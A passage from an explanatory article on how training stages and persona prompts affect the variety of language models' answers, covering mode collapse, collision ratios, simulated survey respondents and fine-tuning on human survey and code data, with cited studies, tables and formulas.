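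| Model | Base | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

The biggest increase came with supervised fine-tuning. Some of it only reflects models learning to answer a question at all, so Parikh also compared the probabilities that the base models gave to the panel's leading answers, about six per category. The base models already ranked the panel's favourite first in 56 to 68 per cent of categories, compared with 17 per cent by chance, so much of the ranking came from pretraining. Fine-tuning sharpened it. Olmo 3.1 32B ranked the favourite first in 68 per cent of categories both before and after fine-tuning, but the favourite's share of the probability rose from 44 to 58 per cent.

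This does not show that the ranking comes from human writing, because pretraining data now include text generated by earlier models. Typicality bias could also push different companies' models towards the same familiar answers, but it acts through preference training, which had little effect on these one-word answers.

"Serendipity" fits the pretraining account less well. Olmo 3.1 32B never produced it in 199 attempts as a base model, but produced it 14 per cent of the time after fine-tuning. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. In some of them, a simulated tool returns random words, and "serendipity" is the word it returns most often. This suggests that *distillation*, which means training a model on another model's output, can pass on a favourite word. The link is only a correlation, and the smaller Olmo and Tulu models never produced the word. To test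 the link, Parikh proposes training an open base model with and without these examples.

Hamilton and Mimno identified 11 words, including Elias and lighthouse, at least one of which appeared in 88 per cent of the generated stories but only 3.9 per cent of the stories in Olmo 3's post-training data. The share rose from 3.0 per cent in the SFT data to 8.0 per cent in the DPO data and 10.9 per cent in the reinforcement-learning data. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite this work as tracing the pattern to its source, but Hamilton and Mimno conclude that the words' frequency in the training data cannot explain the pattern. They speculate that alignment steers models away from the copyrighted characters and adult content in many of the other stories, so a few safe stories have a large influence.

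Post-training can greatly change the degree of agreement. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same base model, yet scored 1.61 and 3.23 bits in the census. V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 categories, while V3.2 did so in only 7. DeepSeek trained V3-0324 partly on output from a reasoning model, and V3.2 also has such output in its ancestry, so distillation alone does not determine how uniform a model becomes.

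Shared rare answers are better evidence of copying than shared common ones, just as two students who make the same unusual mistake are more suspicious than two who both answer correctly. Parikh found that models from the same family share particular rare answers more often than their general tendency to avoid favourites would predict. None of the 5,460 pairs of models stood out, but 96 categories are only enough to detect the strongest links. The census therefore cannot show whether different companies' models agree because they learned from one another.

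## Simulated individuals and the average of the crowd

Combining several models adds little variety when their most likely answers are the same. Another approach is to have one model simulate many people, usually by describing a different person in each prompt. To find out whether the simulated people differ, researchers have to separate the variation within each person's answers from the variation between people.

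### Variation within and between people

Suppose half of a group's orders at a café are espressos and half are lattes. Perhaps half the people always order espresso and the others always order latte, or perhaps everyone chooses at random each day. One order per person gives the same counts in both cases, but a second order from each person distinguishes them, because nobody changes their order in the first case and about half the people do in the second.

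For numerical answers, the total variance is the sum of two parts:

total variance = average variance within a person + variance between people's own averages.

Running one prompt many times produces a group of the second kind, because every run draws from the same distribution and all the variance lies within a single simulated person. A model could have a perfect collision ratio on every question and still not simulate a group of distinct people.

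### Colours and concepts

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, compared simulated people with real ones on two tasks. In the first, people saw words such as "chalk" and "obligation" and picked the colour they most associated with each from 88 options. They did this twice, so the data show how much each person's choices vary. The models simulated 150 people and gave two colour codes per person for each of 199 words.

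The *internal distance* is the perceived difference between a person's two colours for a word. The *population distance* is the average difference between the colours that different people chose. The diversity score for a word *w* averages the gap between the two over *S* people:

*d*_w = (1/*S*) Σ |internal(*s*) − population(*s*)| / √2.

The average score for people was 15.82.

As printed, the formula takes the absolute value before averaging, so it wrongly counts chance variation within people as a difference between them. Suppose red and blue are 100 units apart. If half the people always choose red and half always choose blue, every internal distance is 0 and the population distance is about 50. If everyone chooses at random, half the internal distances are 0, half are 100, and the population distance is still about 50. Both groups score about 35, although only the first contains people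 who differ from one another. The researchers' plots of the two distances are better evidence. They show that internal distances were generally below population distances for people, but nearly equal to them for every model in every setting.

The second task comes from *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023). Participants judge similarities among ten animals and among ten US politicians, such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. A clustering program then groups people who judge a word in the same way. It adds people one at a time, placing each in an existing group, with larger groups more likely, or in a new one. It then adjusts the groups to fit the judgements. The diversity score is the probability that a word has more than one group, which was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Random answers do little to raise this score because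 they have no shared pattern.

Murthy and colleagues tried to simulate different individuals by raising the temperature to 1.5 or 2.0 and adding a persona that gave a race, gender, home town, age and occupation. As controls, they replaced the persona with an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia or with the same sentence with its words scrambled.

### Aligned and unaligned models

The study covers five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. One model in each pair had preference training, which the researchers call alignment. No model reached the human score for colours, and only a few unaligned models reached it for concepts. In regressions over the tested settings, alignment lowered the colour score by 0.495 and the probability of more than one concept by 0.079. If the colour coefficient is in the same units as the score, it equals about 3 per cent of the human score. Most of the gap between models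 and people therefore existed without alignment.

The evidence about alignment is also limited, and little of it concerns RLHF in particular. The researchers left out the base Llama 2 model from both tasks and an unaligned model called Tulu from the colour task, because at least 70 per cent of their replies were invalid. Llama 2 belonged to the only pair whose preference training used human judgements. In the remaining complete pairs, AI models made the judgements, and one supposedly unaligned model had already had some reinforcement learning.

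In the concept task, two simulated people disagreed, on average, at least as often as two real people. But these disagreements rarely divided the simulated people into groups with shared views, so much of the variation was noise. The models also didn't reproduce the greater diversity of people's judgements about politicians. Unrelated and scrambled sentences in the prompt increased diversity more than personas did, which suggests that the increase came from disturbing the model rather than from simulating different backgrounds.

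A later test with newer models also found too little variety. In *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?*, Qiu, Brisebois and Sun (2025) used data from 106 people who had a minute to name words beginning with F. For each person, they gave the models the person's age, education and number of correct answers, and asked for a matching list. The table shows some of the results.

| Source of the 106 lists | Different words | Words in only one list |
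|---|---|---|
| People | 476 | 201 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 226 | 73 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 158 | 40 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 110 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73 | 20 |

More reasoning increased the number of different words for GPT-5.2 but reduced it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Simulating each person with a randomly chosen model did not match human variety, probably because the models' vocabularies overlap. Because the study has only one list per person, it cannot separate variation within people from variation between them.

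### What richer personas add

The personas in these studies contain only a few facts, so more detail might help. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 personas from real participants in the European Social Survey. Each had 31 attributes, including country, income, health and personal values. The models then answered 15 other questions from the survey. The table divides the variance of the answers into the part that a regression can predict from the attributes and the rest, scaled so that people's total variance is 1.

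| Who answered | Predictable from the persona | Not predictable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.615 |

Gemini's total variance is close to the human total, but it comes mainly from differences between profiles, whereas real people who share a profile also differ a great deal. If a model answered as a random person with a given profile, its answers would vary between runs about as much as those of real people with that profile, whose variance is 0.808. When Suchecki and Florès gave GPT-5-mini the same personas three times, the variance between runs was 0.098, or 12 per cent of the human figure.

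The effect differed between questions. When asked about interest in politics, GPT-5-mini answered "Quite interested" for 89 per cent of personas. On whether children should learn obedience, its answers had almost one and a half times the variance of people's answers. About two thirds of the predictable part of that variance came from how much the persona valued following rules. Rich personas can thus exaggerate differences between kinds of people while leaving out the variety within each kind.

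Removing information from the personas made the answers less varied, which was equally unrealistic. A real population's answers vary just as much whether or not a researcher knows everyone's income. When Suchecki and Florès removed the three most influential attributes for each question, the variance of GPT-5-mini's answers fell from 0.613 to 0.428. The model moved towards common answers instead of filling in the missing details at random.

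Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, found similar exaggeration in a personality test. They gave eight models 1,144 personas with 26 attributes, including low, neutral or high levels of each personality trait. In every model that followed these levels closely, the high and low groups differed by more than 6 standard deviations, and in Qwen3-32B by 13.7. The researchers compare this with differences of 0.1 to 0.5 between ordinary groups of people, but that standard is too strict because the prompts assigned the traits. Still, the models' differences were larger than the roughly 4 standard deviations that would separate the top and bottom thirds of people with normally distributed scores. Adding more personas did little to produce the kinds of human answers that the models had missed.

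Richer personas carry some information about individuals. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) measured how well GPT-4.1 predicted each person's deviation from the average answer to a question. Without a persona, its predictions explained 0.10 per cent of the variance in these deviations. Demographic details raised this to 2.19 per cent, and full records of earlier surveys raised it to 4.44 per cent. When the researchers compared the predictions for each person with somebody else's answers, the figure fell to almost zero, so the model was using the personas.

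Some of the rest reflects stable differences between people. In a related dataset, where people answered the same questions about four weeks apart, 61 per cent of the variance in deviations was stable. Most of this stable variance was specific to particular questions. For example, someone may like jazz and dislike coriander more than most people do, and a general description is unlikely to reveal either. Given the same records, a regression trained on other participants' answers explained 9 per cent of the deviations, twice as much as GPT-4.1, so GPT-4.1 also missed some of the information in the records.

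Other evidence is more favourable to personas. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which detailed life stories brought the distribution of answers closer to the human one and interviews helped with simulating individuals. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that suggesting a person's background through a name and using an interview format led to fewer stereotyped words in self-descriptions than the alternatives and, for most models, more variety. More varied self-descriptions do not show that the simulated people would differ as real people do on other questions.

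### An answer close to everyone

An answer near the average can seem to represent individuals well. The ten coffee drinkers from earlier drink 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 7 cups a day, with a mean of 2. A model that always answers 2 is wrong by 1.6 cups on average, while two drinkers differ by 2.4 cups on average. Each drinker is also closer to 2 than to the other nine on average. Someone who drinks no coffee is 2 cups from the model's answer and an average of 2.2 cups from the other drinkers. For the seven-cup drinker, the distances are 5 and 5.6 cups.

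Yet ten copies of the answer 2 would suggest that these people never disagree. The same thing happens in any population. If the mean is μ and the variance is σ², the average squared distance from a fixed answer *m* to a person is

σ² + (*m* − μ)²,

and the average squared distance between two people drawn independently is 2σ². A fixed answer is therefore closer to people than they are to each other whenever it lies within one standard deviation of the mean. For the coffee drinkers, the standard deviation is 2.1 cups, so a model that always answered 0 or 4 would also pass this test.

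Ahn and colleagues compared language models with a rule that predicts, for each person, the average of other people's answers to the question. The rule was more accurate in all four of their datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100, although it uses no information about the individual. In one dataset, the model was 89.0 per cent as accurate as people were at reproducing their own earlier answers, while the rule was 92.6 per cent as accurate.

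### How many people a model is worth

A model whose answers are close to the crowd's average is useful to a researcher who wants that average. Trott (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds*, asked how many people's ratings one would have to average to do better than GPT-4. The "gold standard" was a set of published averages for four kinds of judgement about English words. Trott collected new ratings, averaged them over groups of different sizes, and correlated each result with the published averages. The *number needed to beat* is the size of the smallest group that did significantly better than a single set of ratings from GPT-4 at a temperature of 0.

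| What people rated | Correlation, GPT-4 | Correlation, one person | Number needed to beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| How concrete a word is | 0.80 | 0.67 | 3 |
| How related two uses of a word are | 0.80 | 0.78 | 2 |
| How positive a word is | 0.75 | 0.55 | 11 |
| How much a word sounds like its meaning | 0.60 | 0.37 | 5 to 8 |

GPT-4 thus did better than one person, but never as well as a large crowd. The exact numbers depend on the method. With a different type of correlation, one person was enough for relatedness, and no group beat GPT-4 for positivity.

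They also depend on the raters. If raters are equally reliable and their errors are independent, and one person's ratings have a correlation of *r* with the true averages, the average of *k* people has a correlation of

*r*_k = *r*√*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*²).

With *r* at 0.55, three people are enough to reach 0.75, the same as GPT-4. The 11 in the table may therefore reflect uneven raters as much as the model. Trott notes that correlations varied between word lists and that some lists had more participants than others.

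Newer models can also predict averages well. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), GPT-5's estimates of how appropriate people consider everyday behaviour explained 91 per cent of the variance in the average ratings. The model did better than the vast majority of individual people. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), averaging more human raters greatly improved agreement with the group mean, but averaging several model judges helped only a little. The models' errors may be less independent than people's.

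### When the average is useful

A psychologist choosing 50 concrete and 50 abstract words for an experiment needs only one concreteness rating per word, and treats differences between individual raters as errors to average out. A model's ratings can then save money or supplement a small sample. Trott found that averaging GPT-4's ratings with those of a few people gave better results than using the people's ratings alone. With larger groups, giving GPT-4 half the total weight eventually made the results worse, so its share had to shrink as the group grew.

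Researchers still need some human ratings to check the model, because a correlation does not show whether all its ratings are too high or have shifted towards the ideal. In the data of Suchecki and Florès, the models' average answers differed from people's by 0.44 to 0.50 of a standard deviation, depending on the model. The reliability of the human averages also limits the correlation. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) points out that if this reliability is 0.8, no estimate can be expected to correlate with the averages above √0.8, or about 0.89.

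Averages mislead when the question is about disagreement. If half a population rates a politician 1 out of 7 and the other half gives a 7, the mean is 4, a rating nobody gave. Simulated people who cluster near the mean also make studies look more precise than they are. The sample size needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance of the answers. A researcher who planned a survey using GPT-5-mini's variance, which is 0.615 of the human level, would recruit 38 per cent fewer people than needed.

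## Survey answers and the effect of fine-tuning on human data

Fine-tuning a model on survey responses can bring the spread of its answers closer to people's. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small models using three large surveys, and for a typical question and group, the models' answers became about as varied as people's. But the models had trained on the same questions. In studies that tested new questions, fine-tuning closed only part of the gap between the models' answers and people's, and one model's answers became more accurate but less varied.

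### Models as survey respondents

Surveys are slow and expensive, so social scientists and companies have looked for ways to simulate respondents. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, gave the base model GPT-3 short descriptions of real participants in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running political survey. According to *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), the simulated answers had tetrachoric correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with the human ones. Tetrachoric correlations, which are used for questions with two possible answers, do not show whether the model gave each answer as often as people did.

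Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared models' answers with Americans' answers to 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center panels and found that later models matched them less closely. One model trained with human feedback, text-davinci-003, gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 per cent. It expressed the dominant view of certain groups and left out the views of people who disagreed.

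In one experiment, ChatGPT played ANES participants and rated its feelings towards groups such as Democrats and Muslims from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The average ratings were fairly close to people's, but many ratings varied much less. Nearly half of the estimated relationships between people's characteristics and their ratings differed significantly from the human ones, and about a third of those had the opposite sign. In *Beyond the Mean*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) list this among several audits in which models' answers varied less than people's. Grief-Albert and colleagues observe that the studies with negative results mostly tested post-trained models, which may partly explain why GPT-3 had looked so promising.

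In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested four models in studies with 3,200 people and 16 demographic identities. They found that models misportray groups and flatten them, making their members seem too alike. They add that naming an identity in a prompt can imply that it determines what a person thinks.

The broadest test, *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026), benchmarks 15 models on seven surveys. It covers how often each answer occurs, how answers relate to one another, and the order of events in people's lives. The models tended to reduce a varied population to a few simple types. The prompts contained little information about each person, so this result may not hold for richer descriptions. Xie and colleagues also report early signs that training on social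 data makes the simulations more realistic.

### Why answers can vary too much or too little

Suppose researchers fine-tune the same model many times, each time on a new sample of people's answers. Each run produces a slightly different model distribution *q*. Let *p* be the population distribution, and let the bias *b*(*a*) be the average of *q*(*a*) over the runs minus *p*(*a*). Skobelev and colleagues show that the expected collision ratio, which compares how often two model answers match with how often two people's do, is

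E[R] = 1 + [V + Σ *b*(*a*)² + 2 Σ *p*(*a*) *b*(*a*)] / C(*p*).

V is the variance of *q*(*a*) between runs, summed over all answers. The average of a squared number is its variance plus the square of its average, so the average of *q*(*a*)² is the variance of *q*(*a*) plus (*p*(*a*) + *b*(*a*))². Expanding the square, summing over all answers and dividing by C(*p*) gives the formula.

V and the squared bias are never negative, so they push towards mode collapse. The last term, which Skobelev and colleagues call the alignment term, can have either sign. It is positive when the model gives too much probability to common answers and negative when it gives too much to rare ones.

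The ten coffee drinkers have a collision probability of 0.20. The four models in the table have fixed probabilities, so V is zero, and each model's collision probability is 0.20 plus its squared bias and alignment term.

| Model | Squared bias | Alignment term | Collision probability | Collision ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 0 | 0.60 | +0.20 | 1 | 5 |
| Always answers 2 | 0.80 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
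| Always answers 7 | 1.00 | −0.20 | 1 | 5 |
| Gives 0 to 9 equal chances | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.5 |

Only the last model is over-dispersed. It spreads its probability over answers that few or none of the drinkers gave, which makes the alignment term negative, and its squared bias is too small to offset this.

Variance alone can cause mode collapse. Suppose a program copies the frequencies in *n* answers drawn at random from the population. It has no bias, because no answer is favoured on average, but in any one sample some answers are more common than they should be by chance. If *N* is the population's effective number of answers, the expected ratio is

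1 + (*N* − 1)/*n*.

For the coffee drinkers *N* is 5, so the ratio is 1.4 with ten sampled answers and 1.04 with 100. The errors can multiply over a long text. If 100 continuations are equally likely at every step and the program has 1,000 examples of each context, the ratio is 1.099 after one step and about 112 after 50. These figures are only illustrations, because a neural network shares what it learns between contexts instead of keeping a separate count for each.

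### How much a low loss guarantees

A model's excess loss, or KL divergence, limits the gap between the two collision probabilities:

|C(*q*) − C(*p*)| ≤ √KL(*p* ‖ *q*).

In the proof, the collision probability is the average of a score over pairs of answers, where a match scores 1 and anything else scores 0. Replacing human pairs with model pairs can change that average by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions of pairs. Pinsker's inequality bounds this distance by the square root of half the KL divergence between them. The divergence for two independent answers is twice the divergence for one, so the collision probability can change by at most the square root of the divergence for one answer.

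The bound allows large errors. A KL divergence of 0.01 permits a gap of 0.1, which is half the coffee drinkers' collision probability, so the ratio could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5. To guarantee a ratio between 0.9 and 1.1, the divergence must be at most 0.0004. For an answer of 100 tokens with an average divergence of 0.01 per token, the total divergence is 1, and the bound allows a gap of any size.

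After full training on the surveys, the median KL divergence was between 0.012 and 0.045, depending on the model and survey. The theorem allows gaps of 0.11 to 0.21 at those divergences, but the median gaps were only 0.018 to 0.031. It does not explain why the gaps were so much smaller, so the case for fine-tuning rests mainly on the experiments.

### Invented languages with known probabilities

To measure each term in the formula, Skobelev and colleagues invented two languages in which the previous 16 tokens determine the exact probability of the next one. For each language, they trained 10,000 small models, 100 at each of 100 sample sizes.

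In one language, the models started from random weights and gave broadly similar probabilities to all 1,024 tokens before training. Their collision ratio was then about 0.24, which is strong over-dispersion. They were still over-dispersed after training on 32,000 sequences, the smallest training size. At most larger sizes, up to a million sequences, variance and squared bias outweighed the alignment term, and the models showed mode collapse.

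In the other language, the researchers first trained the models to favour 32 common tokens. The ratio for these models started at about 5.2 and was still 4.5 after training on 500 sequences. By then the alignment term had turned negative, so the excess no longer came from favouring common tokens. Most of it was variance between runs. At intermediate sample sizes, where the alignment term was positive, it accounted for at most 31 per cent of the excess.

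Skobelev and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning has no built-in tendency towards mode collapse or over-dispersion. The formula supports this, since the alignment term can outweigh the other two. But with random starting weights, too little data usually led to mode collapse. The two languages also differed in vocabulary, model size and other respects, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the starting distribution.

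### Four small models and three surveys

The main experiment used data from the ANES, 22 countries in the World Values Survey (WVS), and the General Social Survey (GSS), which has covered US adults since 1972. Skobelev and colleagues grouped respondents by characteristics such as age, sex, education and region. Each prompt described a group, asked one of the survey's questions and listed the options by letter. The researchers read the probability of each letter directly from the model, so decoding settings had no effect on the results.

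They fine-tuned four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones, here less than 1 per cent of the total. Each training example was one person's answer to one question. The table shows the median collision ratio over all pairs of a question and a group with at least 60 respondents, before and after fine-tuning on the full dataset.

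| Model | GSS | WVS | ANES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 to 1.00 | 2.42 to 1.00 | 2.05 to 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 to 1.01 | 2.92 to 1.01 | 2.53 to 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61 to 1.00 | 2.02 to 1.01 | 1.77 to 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99 to 0.99 | 1.04 to 1.02 | 1.10 to 1.01 |

Supervised fine-tuning on examples from two AI models narrowed the range of answers the Olmo 3 Think models gave. Here, fine-tuning with the same kind of loss widened the range, because the training examples contained each answer as often as people gave it.

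The full datasets contain between 1.5 and 4.7 million training examples, but beyond about 3,000 examples the ratio stayed within 10 per cent of 1 for all 12 combinations of model and survey. Very small datasets could make the ratio worse. The smaller Qwen model's ratio on the GSS started close to 1 and rose to 2.22 with a small dataset, then fell back as the dataset grew.

Choi and colleagues found another risk with small datasets. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 74 of the 1,466 participants in a South Korean survey, in which people rated the accuracy of 36 claims about COVID-19 on a four-point scale. The remaining participants rated the false claims 2.04 on average. A version of the model that wrote its answers as text rated them 1.57, while a version with an added classifier, which chose directly among the options, rated them 2.01. Both versions were trained on the same 74 people, so the difference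 came from the form of the output.

Skobelev and colleagues also checked that their models had not just memorised individuals. When they compared the models with respondents held out from training, the median ratios were 1.01 to 1.05. But the held-out respondents answered the same questions as the respondents in the training data. The full training sets averaged about 12,500 answers per question for the GSS and 38,000 for the ANES. A researcher with that many answers can count them, so a model is useful mainly for questions or groups that the data don't cover.

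### The right spread with the wrong answers

A model can have a ratio of 1 and still make large errors. Before fine-tuning, the smaller Qwen model had median ratios of 0.99 to 1.10, but no untuned model had a median total variation distance below 0.32 on any survey. This means that for a typical question and group, at least 32 per cent of the model's probability was on the wrong options. Full training reduced the median distance to 0.06 to 0.11, depending on the model and survey, so it corrected which answers the models gave as well as how much they varied.

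Adjusting the temperature can produce a perfect ratio without correcting the model's answers. In an example from Skobelev and colleagues, people choose six options 30, 5, 5, 5, 25 and 30 per cent of the time, while a model chooses them 50, 25, 12, 7, 4 and 2 per cent of the time. People's effective number of answers is 4, and at some temperature the model's is also 4, so the ratio is perfect. But temperature never changes the ranking of the options, so the last option remains the model's least likely answer, although it is one of the two that people choose most often.

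The medians also don't show how much individual questions differ. The median can be 1 even when some groups appear nearly unanimous and others far too divided. A researcher interested in one group would need to check that group's answers.

### Programs that vary more than people's

The clearest cases of over-dispersion in a trained model's longer answers come from an experiment by Skobelev and colleagues on computer programs. They used CodeNet, a collection of programs that people submitted to programming contests. Each model wrote 32 Python programs for each of 2,647 problems.

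The researchers scored each pair of programs for structural similarity. They turned each program into a tree, ignoring names and formatting, and counted the fewest insertions, deletions and relabellings that would change one tree into the other. They then divided this count by the total number of nodes in both trees and subtracted the result from 1. Two programs whose trees have 34 nodes each and differ by two edits have a similarity of 1 − 2/68, or 0.97.

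The table compares each model before and after full fine-tuning on accepted human programs. It includes only the problems with measurable results at both stages. The last column shows how many of each model's outputs were valid Python.

| Model | Collision ratio | Valid Python |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.04 to 0.97 | 95% to 91% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.64 to 0.97 | 99% to 92% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.84 to 1.00 | 14% to 90% |
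| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.74 to 0.92 | 43% to 67% |

All four ratios moved closer to 1, though Gemma 2's barely did, going from 1.04 to 0.97. Both Qwen models' programs were initially more varied than people's.

Faulty programs may account for part of that variety, because the models' programs only had to be valid Python, while the human programs had all passed the contest's tests. The larger Qwen model writes out its reasoning by default, and the researchers cut off every output at 1,024 tokens. This may be why so few of its outputs were valid at first, and why its ratio rests on only 986 of the problems. CodeNet can also contain several accepted revisions by the same person. These probably resemble one another, which would make the human programs look less varied and lower the models' ratios.

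The programs are therefore weaker evidence than the survey answers, for which the researchers knew the exact probability of every option. But the programs still show that the smaller Qwen model can match people's variety on one kind of task and exceed it on another.

### New questions, countries and groups

A model used in place of a survey has to predict answers to questions that nobody has asked yet. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained base models on 3,229 questions from Pew surveys, each paired with the distribution of answers from each of 22 US groups. They minimised the forward KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. They tested the models on Pew questions about other topics and on 133 questions from the GSS, a survey run by a different institution.

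The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the human answers for the largest model, Llama-3-70B. The last row gives the typical distance between two samples of the same people.

| Source of the answers | New Pew topics | GSS |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share for every option | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama-3-70B with the best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama-3-70B after fine-tuning | 0.094 | 0.096 |
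| Resampled human respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Fine-tuning reduced the distance by 32 per cent on the new Pew topics and 40 per cent on the GSS. The remaining distance was about three times what sampling error would produce. The measure combines spread with location, so it doesn't show how much of the remaining error comes from missing variety.

The improvement also carried over to new groups. For the smaller Llama-2-7B, fine-tuning closed an average of 47 per cent of the gap between prompting and the resampled human answers for the 22 groups in the training data, and 45 per cent for four age groups that were not in it. By extrapolating their results, Suh and colleagues estimate that Mistral-7B would need a dataset 25 times as large to lower its distance from 0.096 to 0.07.

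In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on World Values Survey answers from 46 countries, then tested them on other countries and on questions about other subjects. Their score is one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, so identical distributions score 1. Fine-tuning raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from about 0.65 to between 0.88 and 0.89 on familiar questions in new countries, and from about 0.59 to about 0.78 on new questions.

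A control experiment suggests that the model learned little about individual countries that it could apply to new questions. On new questions in familiar countries, fine-tuning raised the score from 0.585 to 0.777. When Cao and colleagues replaced the country in the prompt with a random one, the fine-tuned model still scored 0.756, so about 89 per cent of the improvement did not depend on naming the right country. The model had mostly learned how answers to survey questions tend to be distributed. The predictions of all the models, fine-tuned or not, also differed less between countries than people's answers did.

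### When fine-tuning makes answers less varied

In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) reports a less favourable result. Ziaei trained models on 15 WVS questions from 12 countries and tested them on six others. Each prompt described one respondent in about 60 words, including the person's values, religion and trust in others. Ziaei measured spread as the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of people's answers, so 1 means the spreads match and lower values mean the model's answers vary too little.

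The most accurate model was a 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model. Fine-tuning raised the share of people whose answer it predicted exactly from 49.7 to 57.9 per cent, but lowered the spread of its answers from 0.64 to 0.50. For Nigeria the spread was 0.11, so the simulated Nigerians gave nearly the same answers. The spread was between 0.70 and 0.87 for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries.

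Accuracy is a poor target for a simulated population. Giving every respondent the most common answer to each question would have been right 52.6 per cent of the time, more often than the Tulu model before fine-tuning, but the answers would not have varied between respondents. The untuned base model Llama 3.1 70B had the smallest Wasserstein distance to people's answers, though it was less accurate than the fine-tuned Tulu model. Its spread was 1.22, another case of over-dispersion.

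Different training methods may explain why these results seem to contradict the finding that survey data restore variety. Ziaei fine-tuned the Tulu model with DPO, which gives the model no distribution to match, while Skobelev and colleagues used cross-entropy on people's answers. When Ziaei used ordinary supervised fine-tuning on a smaller Qwen model, that model's spread fell less, from 0.73 to 0.68.

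The Qwen result also comes from greedy decoding. If a model assigns a 60 per cent probability to "yes" for people with some profile, greedy decoding answers "yes" for all of them. Sampling at a temperature of 1 would avoid this, but Ziaei tried it only with models fine-tuned by DPO. For the Tulu model, it changed 3.7 per cent of the answers and raised the spread from 0.50 to 0.51, so that model's probabilities were themselves too concentrated.

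The number of training questions may matter too. A model trained on fifteen questions has little chance to learn how opinions vary in general, while Suh and colleagues used more than 3,000. No study here has trained a model by supervised fine-tuning on thousands of questions and then measured its collision ratio on new ones. The evidence therefore supports some transfer from people's answers to new questions, but it doesn't show whether the model's answers to those questions would have the right amount of variety.

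Other remedies had limited success. Ziaei tried reinforcement learning with a reward for matching the human distribution, but the Qwen model's spread fell to 0.21. Mixing the fine-tuned Tulu model's answers with those of a model without alignment training raised the spread from 0.51 to 0.62 on a separate test set, but the spread for Nigeria was still only 0.36.

Even a close match to people's answers would not make a model a reliable substitute in an experiment. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, compared three models with 59,508 participants in an experiment across 62 countries. A closer statistical match to the human answers correlated only weakly with better predictions of the treatment's effect. Choosing models or prompts for the closest match could even make those predictions worse. Suppose a warning leads people to drink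 one less cup of coffee a day. A model could reproduce the overall spread of answers but wrongly predict no effect, because it gives the same answers with and without the warning.
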